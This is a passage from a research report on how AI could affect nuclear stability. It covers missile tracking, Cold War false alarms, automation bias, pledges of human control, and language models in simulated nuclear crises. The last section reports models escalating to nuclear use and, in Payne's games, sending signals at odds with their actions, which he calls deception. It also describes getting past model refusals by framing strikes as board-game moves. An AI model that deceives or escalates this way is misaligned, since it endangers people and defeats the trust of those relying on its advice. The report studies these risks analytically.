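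But a country that can track its rival's weapons may still be unable to disarm it. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked. Their case on mobile missiles is also less certain than their title suggests. The United States invested heavily in intercepting signals from Soviet launchers, but Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, expects critics to object to how often Long and Green describe such capabilities with words like "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". The American advantage at sea did not last, because the Soviet Union built quieter submarines and longer-range missiles that it could fire from waters near home. Winter-Levy accepts that Moscow adapted too slowly from roughly the 1960s to the 1980s, but he says the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear arsenal at once.

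The hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 went much worse. The American-led coalition flew about 1,500 strikes against the mobile launchers in 43 days (Loss 2019, *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*). Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed roughly another 20. The Air Force's official survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked the same as launchers to radar and infrared sensors.

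The coalition had advantages that a nuclear attacker would lack. It faced little opposition in the air, had six weeks to search, and could survive its failures. Iraqi crews also had to come out of hiding to fire, whereas a nuclear attacker has to find the launchers before they fire. But the sensors of 1991 were far worse than today's. By the 2003 war, American planners had learned to prepare better, and 15 intelligence agencies and commands worked together to map likely launch areas in advance.

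These two cases suggest where AI would help. The SOSUS recordings contained the sound of Soviet submarines, and computers had to separate it from the noise of the sea. Machine learning should be good at this and might find signals that older methods missed. But if a tanker truck has the same radar and infrared signature as a Scud launcher, the data contain nothing to tell them apart. That would take another kind of sensor or a longer look at how the vehicle behaves. Whether AI can find a hidden weapon therefore depends mainly on whether the weapon gives off a signal at all, which its owner has a lot of control over.

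### Strikes that are only good enough

So far, a first strike has counted as successful only if it leaves the target nothing to retaliate with. AI is unlikely to make such a strike possible against Russia, China or the United States in the next few years. That conclusion is weaker for a state with a few dozen launchers and no missile submarines at sea. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has an 82 per cent chance of destroying all of them if there are 20, compared with 37 per cent if there are 100.

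Loss agrees that AI falls short of what a disarming strike requires, but points out that leaders might settle for less. If they believed an enemy was about to attack anyway, they might strike first to limit the damage, and destroying even half of the enemy's missiles would then be useful. In the model of two states with 100 missiles each, suppose better tracking reduced the share of enemy missiles that would survive a first strike from 90 per cent to 50. The certainty of attack needed to justify striking first would also fall from 90 per cent to 50. That improvement is far easier to achieve than a perfect strike, although a leader who could not accept 50 nuclear explosions at home would still hold back.

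The other state has to plan for that possibility before anyone knows how well the tracking works. Fetter and Sankaran expect that a capable state could counter tracking with camouflage and deception, but they are unsure whether governments will feel safe relying on this without also building more weapons. China has been building more. Its roughly 320 new silos are easy to find, but an attacker would need 640 warheads to destroy them, at two per silo. Destroying 100 launchers on single roads would take another 1,200. The total of 1,840 is slightly more than the United States has deployed.

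## Would a human in control catch a machine's mistake?

Extra minutes help a leader only if someone can use them to tell a real warning from a false one. Governments have mostly answered worries about AI in nuclear forces by promising to keep a human in control, but this helps only if that human would notice the machine's mistake. The best evidence on this comes from before modern AI, when warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Each time, people decided not to believe them.

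### A test scenario and a 46-cent chip

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes three levels of conference call that American officers used to deal with doubtful warnings. Duty officers at the main command posts began with a missile display conference. If the commander of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that runs missile warning, saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only a missile attack conference brought in the president, and nobody had called one by the time of the report.

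On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. Staff could not tell at first that it was false and began to alert other commands. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter how the error was caught. Some sensors also sent their data straight to other command posts, where officers noticed within a minute that it did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles incoming, but radars that were working normally had detected none. In less than six minutes, a threat assessment conference judged the attack false.

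Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and no nuclear unit had gone on higher alert. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The National Security Archive adds that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown was reassuring a president, so his timings may be too favourable.

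In the best-known story about the 1979 alarm, Robert Gates may have confused it with another on 3 June 1980. In a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the former CIA director wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang back to say that other warning systems showed nothing. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The 1980 alarm did begin in the middle of the night, and Odom monitored the conference call about it.

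Brown prematurely told Carter that new rules for the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Hartinger (1980), the commander of NORAD, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it.

A faulty 46-cent circuit caused the next failure. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon after, 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

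Hart and Goldwater found that the duty officers had three reasons to doubt the warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. It still took about half an hour to close the incident, during which an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while searching for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

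In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown called the situation "very serious" and admitted that he had less confidence in the computers, though he still trusted the people checking them. None of these alarms went beyond a threat assessment conference, so nobody asked the president for a decision.

### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, in command at the satellite control centre near Moscow, had to judge whether the launches were real. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the sun, a satellite and a missile base in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. The designers had chosen the viewing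 angle to keep out unwanted sunlight.

Petrov had less to go on than the Americans. Readings from other satellites in the same system matched the warning, according to a case study by the London research institute Chatham House, and his console gave the warning its highest reliability rating. He had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and the rating made him suspicious because the system should not have been able to produce one that high in those conditions. No radar or telescope had confirmed the launches. He also reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

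Petrov would not have ordered a launch himself. He reported to the warning system's headquarters, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. The system may have alerted the General Staff automatically, whatever Petrov reported. If senior officers had believed the alarm, they would probably next have issued a preliminary command that readied the forces to receive a launch order. Chatham House thinks that Soviet policy was to launch only once an attack had begun to land. If so, a false alarm could not have started a war by itself. Blair believed that launch on warning had become central to the Soviet posture, which would put Petrov's decision much closer to a catastrophe.

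### Safeguards or luck?

Brown and the two senators concluded that the safeguards had worked. Brown praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980 and called the bomber alert a prudent precaution against losing the aircraft on the ground.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials learned too little from these errors. The same errors could have gone further under worse conditions, for example during a Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the circuit failed, a Soviet submarine training exercise had led to a threat assessment conference because one missile's early path seemed to point towards the United States. Sagan also objects that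 blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape hides faults in the design of the whole system.

Safeguards mattered more than luck in the American cases. Officers at separate command posts reached the same conclusion within minutes, using evidence that any trained colleague would have checked. The Soviet case depended more on chance, because Petrov was covering for a sick colleague, and someone with less experience of the computer might have trusted it. Nobody knows whether the officers above him would have caught the error (see "Does the Cold War record carry over to AI?" for what survival by luck would imply).

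A second source of data saved the Americans as much as good judgement did. People can do badly without one. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defence officers mistook a Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance plane, and a fighter pilot shot it down on their orders, killing all 269 people on board.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an excellent warning system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that an attack is expected on one day in a million, that the system catches 99.9 per cent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days there would be about one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

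0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 100) ≈ 1 per cent

The answer depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm.

| How often an attack is expected | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One day in a million | 1% |
| One day in 10,000 | 50% |
| One day in 1,000 | 91% |

A human in control ought to dismiss a signal in a quiet year but take the same signal very seriously in a crisis. As a result, a false alarm is most dangerous when leaders already expect war. A reliability score on a screen is not enough to judge the signal, because it does not include the political situation. Agahi makes a similar point when she distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a threat.

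The real American system gave false alarms far more often than the one in the example. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, another 147 about possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. No attack took place. Counting only the four threat assessment conferences, the false-alarm rate was more than 70 times the one assumed above.

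A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors have different causes from the first's. If two independent systems, each as good as the one in the example, both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises from 1 per cent to 99. If they share a weakness, so that one system repeats the other's false alarms one time in ten, the chance is only about 9 per cent. Petrov's satellites agreed with each other and were wrong. Software that merges satellite and radar data into one picture could create the same problem, because a single flaw in the software could affect both.

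### Why AI warnings are harder to check

AI could prevent some false alarms. A program could recognise a string of random 2s as a fault, although NORAD managed that with ordinary error-checking after 1980. But it is hard to predict how the program would behave in a real crisis.

Engineers can train warning software on many missile tests and space launches, but not on a real nuclear attack. They have to simulate one from their own guesses about how an enemy would attack, and an enemy has good reason to do something else. A program trained on simulated attacks with hundreds of missiles might miss a small strike meant to destroy the command system, but one that treated five missiles as an attack would have reinforced the false alarm Petrov faced.

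The false alarms also had causes that designers had not foreseen. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. In October 1979 another radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) called the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but warned that sensors could always produce false launch reports because no system can cover every exception. Machine learning doesn't remove this limit, and it makes the exceptions harder to predict, since nobody wrote down the rules the program follows. After Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle. That was a better remedy than improving how the old images were interpreted, because at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

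Spoofing, or deliberately feeding false signals to a sensor or computer, would remove the clues that people relied on. The errors of 1979 and 1980 contradicted the other data because nobody had designed them to deceive, but an attacker would try to make all the data agree. An attacker might also send obvious nonsense first, so that crews would dismiss the real attack that followed. Hart and Goldwater doubted whether crews could have handled that, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a true one.

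Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. Greater accuracy can make errors harder to catch. If AI cut false alarms from one day in 10,000 to one in 100,000, an alarm in quiet times would still be false about 91 per cent of the time, but false alarms would come only about once in 270 years, so almost no officer would have seen the system fail. Petrov and his superiors were protected by knowing that their system was unreliable.

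### What experiments show about trusting machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. It can lead people to miss problems because the machine did not flag them, or to follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. In nuclear warning, the second error could turn a false alarm into a launch.

In an early experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. According to Aviation Today (2000), those with the aid responded far less reliably than those who relied on their instruments alone. They had used the aid in place of the checking it was supposed to support.

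Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether knowing about AI protects people from relying on it too much. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. People who knew a little more relied on it too much. Overreliance then levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. Task difficulty also affected the results, as did whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

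If this holds for officers, a short introductory course could be worse than none, because it might make crews comfortable with a system without teaching them enough to recognise its failures.

The most relevant recent experiment is more encouraging. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same kind of task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and practice with AI may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it.

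The difference may have other causes. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and people who choose a military academy may differ from their peers before any training. The public answered at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Identifying an aircraft in a 12-minute survey is also very different from deciding whether a country is under attack. Earlier studies that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies, so training would have to overcome a bias that consistent accuracy makes worse.

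Overriding a machine's judgment can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under stress. In 2003, by contrast, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft in two accidents and killed three people. Their crews tended by established practice to leave the automated settings on. A human check is therefore useful only when the human has better evidence than the machine, or at least different evidence.

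### Do armed forces want machines they can't trust?

Horowitz replies that they do not, and that leaders dislike giving up control. This makes an automatic launch system unlikely in most countries. The American record supports this, since Brown strengthened the human checks after four threat assessment conferences in nine months.

But militaries do not always get the reliable systems they want. NORAD had been planning its new computers since the 1960s. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered it to use standard equipment that did not meet its needs, and responsibility for the contracts was split among several offices. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, had been warning about these problems since 1978, before the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Hart and Goldwater complained that missile-warning computers were bought under the same rules as payroll machines.

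Leaders may also not feel they are giving up control when software only sorts the evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. An officer who would never let a program launch a missile might willingly let it decide which signals deserve attention.

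Agahi cites a conventional attack, the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The strike killed more than 150 people in February 2026. Bad intelligence can also mislead human analysts, so the strike is evidence of automation bias only if an AI assessment pointed to the school and someone accepted it too readily.

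### What governments have promised

France, Britain and the United States made the most detailed pledge, for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. By including "informing", the pledge seems to cover warning and analysis as well as the launch order. But it does not define "involvement", and an officer who glances at an AI summary is arguably involved.

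In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement brought in China but covered only that decision. Russia has joined neither pledge.

Discussion at the United Nations has been broader and weaker. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and several nuclear-armed states voted against it. A May 2025 draft by government experts negotiating on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. By then, nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led political declaration that calls for states to train personnel to guard against it. Supporters of stronger rules can also use the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members held another review conference in 2026. However, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the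 treaty, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers conventional war, unlike the earlier pledges, but it is also the hardest to hold anyone to because it is not in writing.

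All of these are political commitments, so a government that broke one would face embarrassment at most, and others might never find out. Inspectors who can count silos have no way to see whether an officer weighed the evidence or simply agreed with the software. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026, so there is no inspection system to build on. States could describe their launch procedures to each other or invite observers to exercises. They would be foolish to share the warning software itself, since a rival could study it and learn how to fool it.

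The pledges are still worth having because they make it harder for an official to propose an automatic launch system at home and give rivals a standard to cite in talks. But the Soviet Perimetr system, which still needed an officer to act, would have satisfied the Biden–Xi wording. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack, or who took the advice of a language model (see "What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?"), would also satisfy it. None of the pledges stops a state from using AI to search for missile launchers, and only the unwritten Shenzhen understanding addresses the choice of conventional targets that might also serve nuclear forces.

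### From a promise to a test

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that they have to depend on them. It proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out comprehensive, independent and regular fail-safe reviews of how nuclear systems might cause accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. These reviews would have to cover intelligence, cyber operations and decision support as well as launch systems. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards".

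The repairs of 1980 suggest some ways to help people catch a machine's mistake. NORAD built a separate site for testing software, so that a simulated attack could not reach the live displays. It gave its own staff a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. A modern equivalent would send sensor data to the officer by at least one route that bypasses the AI.

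Reviewers could also test whether the human check works by planting realistic errors in exercises, including errors that appear on every screen, and counting how many the crews catch. The exercise system would have to be kept separate from the live warning system to avoid repeating the false alarm of 1979. The results would show a government whether it could keep its own promise of human control. A rival would learn less, because most governments would keep the results secret, especially if their crews had done badly.

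## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers even if humans keep control of nuclear weapons. It cites a March 2026 *Washington Post* report that Anthropic's model Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. Commanders may therefore take advice from such software long before any government lets a machine decide, and automation bias could make them too ready to follow it.

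Researchers have put language models into simulated crises to see what advice they would give. Some of the results are alarming, but they depend heavily on how each test works.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, deal with one another for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers did not tell the models that it was a simulation.

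All five models tested escalated at the start, even when no conflict was under way, and all built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2 per cent of its actions in the scenario with no initial conflict, or roughly once per simulation. The worst results came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear, and it once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison suggests that this later training strongly affects whether a model uses nuclear weapons.

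*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a wargame that had no nuclear option. In the game, 214 national-security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated teams doing the same. The players first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

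The models and the experts agreed more than one might expect. Both responded to changes in China's behaviour, and neither responded to the stated accuracy of the AI weapon. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to let the AI weapon pick targets more often than the experts did, but all three models also chose more often to hold fire unless fired upon. Lamparth and colleagues conclude only that models "can be more aggressive" than people.

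The discussions differed more than the decisions. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, and this "farcical harmony" persisted even when they were instructed to debate. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a model to simulate a particular foreign leader.

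### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London tested newer models in a much longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

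On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival, predicted the rival's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions, adapted from an "escalation ladder" that the strategist Herman Kahn devised in the 1960s, ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a large enough lead won the game. Once a model reached the nuclear rungs, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push its action up to three rungs higher, and only that side would know it was an accident.

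Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Claude reached that level in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. However, the count includes every rung of the escalation ladder from the first nuclear strike upwards, and two of those rungs are threats to attack cities, so actual use may have been less common. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung and an accident escalated that choice to all-out war.

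No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Rivals de-escalated after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level actions. For actions at the level of nuclear use, Payne gives two figures, 14 and 18 per cent.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the games. The prompts suggested that the models consider telling the rival that an escalation had been unintended, the kind of explanation for which Washington and Moscow set up their hotline. No model did so, and rivals treated the accidents as deliberate.

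### Deadlines, deception and resolve

Twelve of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The other nine were open-ended and could run for up to 40. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

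Payne concludes that a model which looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. That seems right, but his games cannot show that the deadline caused the change in the models' behaviour, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one deadline scenario, the models read that the side striking first "will likely survive and dominate". In another, they read that, with the regime facing destruction, "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges this problem, but he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline was the cause.

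The deadlines fixed the turn on which the score became final, but they did not give the models less time to think. A player who is behind on the last turn gains nothing by waiting and faces no retaliation, because the game then ends. GPT-5.2 wrote before one nuclear strike that "there is no future turn to recover". A real leader would have to face the enemy's response. These games are therefore weak evidence of how a president would act with seven minutes to judge a warning. They more closely resemble the position of a state that is about to lose a conventional war.

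The models also differed in how often their signals matched their actions. Claude's matched 84 per cent of the time on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, but in the middle, where nuclear threats begin, its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's signals matched its actions only half the time overall, and it called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, which put it at a disadvantage in the open-ended games. Rivals believed in its resolve but had learned to expect restraint, so they escalated. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes, although Gemini had predicted that it would stay conventional.

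Payne treats much of this as deliberate deception, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. In one appendix he describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, while in another he writes that the rival saw them only on the following turn. If the second description is correct, a false signal could have misled the rival about the sender's general reliability, but not about the move it accompanied. Some of the "personalities" also came from the briefing, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with an intuitive style and "bravado". Gemini repeated those words when explaining its strategy. Payne responds that every model played both leaders and kept its own style.

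### What eight models recommended in 151 scenarios

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published in August 2026, tests models with single questions instead of a long game. Its creators work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, and at Scale AI, a company that also develops military decision software for the US government. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme and starting one's own. Jensen and colleagues varied which real country made the decision and asked eight American and Chinese models every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

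In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM, compared with the 40 per cent that random choice would have given. Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended a nuclear attack less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did.

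One sample scenario closely matches the fear behind the commingling argument. In it, China has destroyed half of America's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, and some advisers want a high-yield nuclear response. The only answer reproduced, from Gemini, recommended threatening nuclear force and rejected a first strike as disproportionate.

The models' answers depended heavily on which country they were advising. Averaged over all the models, 31 per cent of answers were nuclear for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and just under 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

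A model's choices about escalation also predicted its other answers poorly. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Every model almost always answered that a state should not build its own nuclear weapons.

For anyone seeking advice, the most worrying result is how often the models gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers to an escalation question were all the same only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For about a quarter of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A commander who asked once would have no way of knowing that the recommendation could change. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness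 in each answer. A user could lower that setting, which would make the advice more consistent but no better.

### One model, three tests

The stilted discussions that Lamparth and colleagues recorded in 2024 now look dated, since Payne's newer models wrote detailed assessments that distinguished one rival from another. The newer results still support the finding that models are sensitive to instructions. It is harder to tell whether newer models are more willing to use nuclear weapons, because Payne's used them far more than GPT-4 did in 2024 but in a very different game.

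GPT-5.2 took part in three tests, so comparing its results shows how much a test's design matters. The third test is in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Each of nine models makes a single move for a country with nuclear weapons against a country without them. Launching wins immediately, and the prompt says that the country's leaders expect to win.

| Test | What follows from a nuclear strike | What GPT-5.2 did |
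|---|---|---|
| Payne | Possible gains in territory and possible retaliation | Reached the level of nuclear use in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing, because the test ends with the recommendation | Recommended nuclear use in fewer than 0.01% of answers, and a nuclear threat in about 15% |
| Touchent | Certain victory and no retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

The first row counts games and the others count single answers, but this explains little of the gap. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so a 0.01 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would result in nuclear use in only about 0.2 per cent of games. Most of the difference must come from the rules, the prompts and the settings.

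Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the rules. In Touchent's scenario where the nuclear-armed side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. The English rate rose to 93 per cent when the model was told to write out all its analysis in English, but was 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models, including GPT-5.2, launched at high rates in every language. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented it as a move in a board game, which means his test can miss a safeguard that would work in ordinary use.

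The rules do not fully explain the results, because Payne's three models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

### What should the models be compared with?

A language model has nothing to lose in a nuclear war, and Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may not share it. But people in a wargame also know that nobody will die, so the fair comparison is with human players given the same briefing and rules. The absence of nuclear use since 1945 is a poor comparison, because hardly any leader has been told that the enemy is about to launch and that the side striking first will survive.

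Some evidence suggests that people would be more cautious. Rivera and colleagues cite similar wargames in which human players took more steps to de-escalate. Both 2024 studies also cite John Emery's research on early American attempts to replace human players with computer models, which led to more nuclear use. But neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play their own scenarios, so nobody can say how much of the 95 per cent figure is due to the models and how much to Payne's game. Human wargames also have limits (see "When new weapons changed the risk of escalation, what did it depend on?").

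The models' training may also tilt the results. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars write more about how states escalate than about how they back down, and that models learn this emphasis from their work. Payne points to Cold War strategy texts that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Fiction might add to this, because escalation makes a more dramatic story, but it could also encourage restraint. Touchent thinks Japanese memories of the atomic bombings, and works such as *Barefoot Gen* and *Godzilla*, may explain why some models show more restraint in Japanese. None of these explanations has much direct support, since outside researchers cannot inspect the training data. If they are right, the tests partly measure what people have written about nuclear war, which may differ from what leaders would do in one.

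### Could models help leaders think about escalation?

Leo Keay argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, that simulations like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation because they are too abstract. He supplies a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames, then runs concrete scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tend to be used when a side is about to lose the regional war, before its survival as a state is in question. Their use usually stays limited, and clear victories are rare. Keay does not claim that the results predict a real war, but he wants leaders to see more of the ways one might unfold.

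His human exercises pointed to the same threshold for nuclear use, which he takes as support. But the model had already received material from human wargames, so the agreement partly reflects that material. Running the model more often doesn't solve this, because repetition makes the results more precise without removing any bias towards limited nuclear war.

Using a model to find ways a war could escalate is easier to defend than using it to estimate how likely they are. A planner who asks how a strike on a radar could lead to nuclear war needs only one plausible route that the staff had missed. The staff can check that route themselves, so it doesn't matter much if the model exaggerates how often it would happen. The danger is that a briefing will present the share of simulated wars that stayed limited as the probability that a real war would.

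### What the simulations can say about deterrence

These experiments show that a language model's advice can change with the country, the language and the wording, or when the same question is asked again. A model that behaves well in one test may not do so in another. A government that relied on such advice without testing it would add a source of error to a crisis. This supports the case that military AI could weaken crisis stability, though the size of the effect depends on what leaders do with the advice.

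These simulations do not show whether nuclear threats deter states. Payne presents his results as a challenge to deterrence theory, but in his game the side that escalated further took territory from the side that held back. Threats against cities also counted in full only after one side had reached the level of nuclear use, so the rules rewarded reaching it. Deterrence between states depends on leaders who fear losing their cities, and no model in these games had anything comparable at stake.

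The experiments on automated threats at least asked people how they would respond. Researchers could take a similar approach here by giving officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, including some advice that is plainly too aggressive, and seeing whether their decisions change. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models work together. Such research would test the step that matters most for deterrence, from a model's recommendation to a person's order.

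## How good have forecasts of military technology been?

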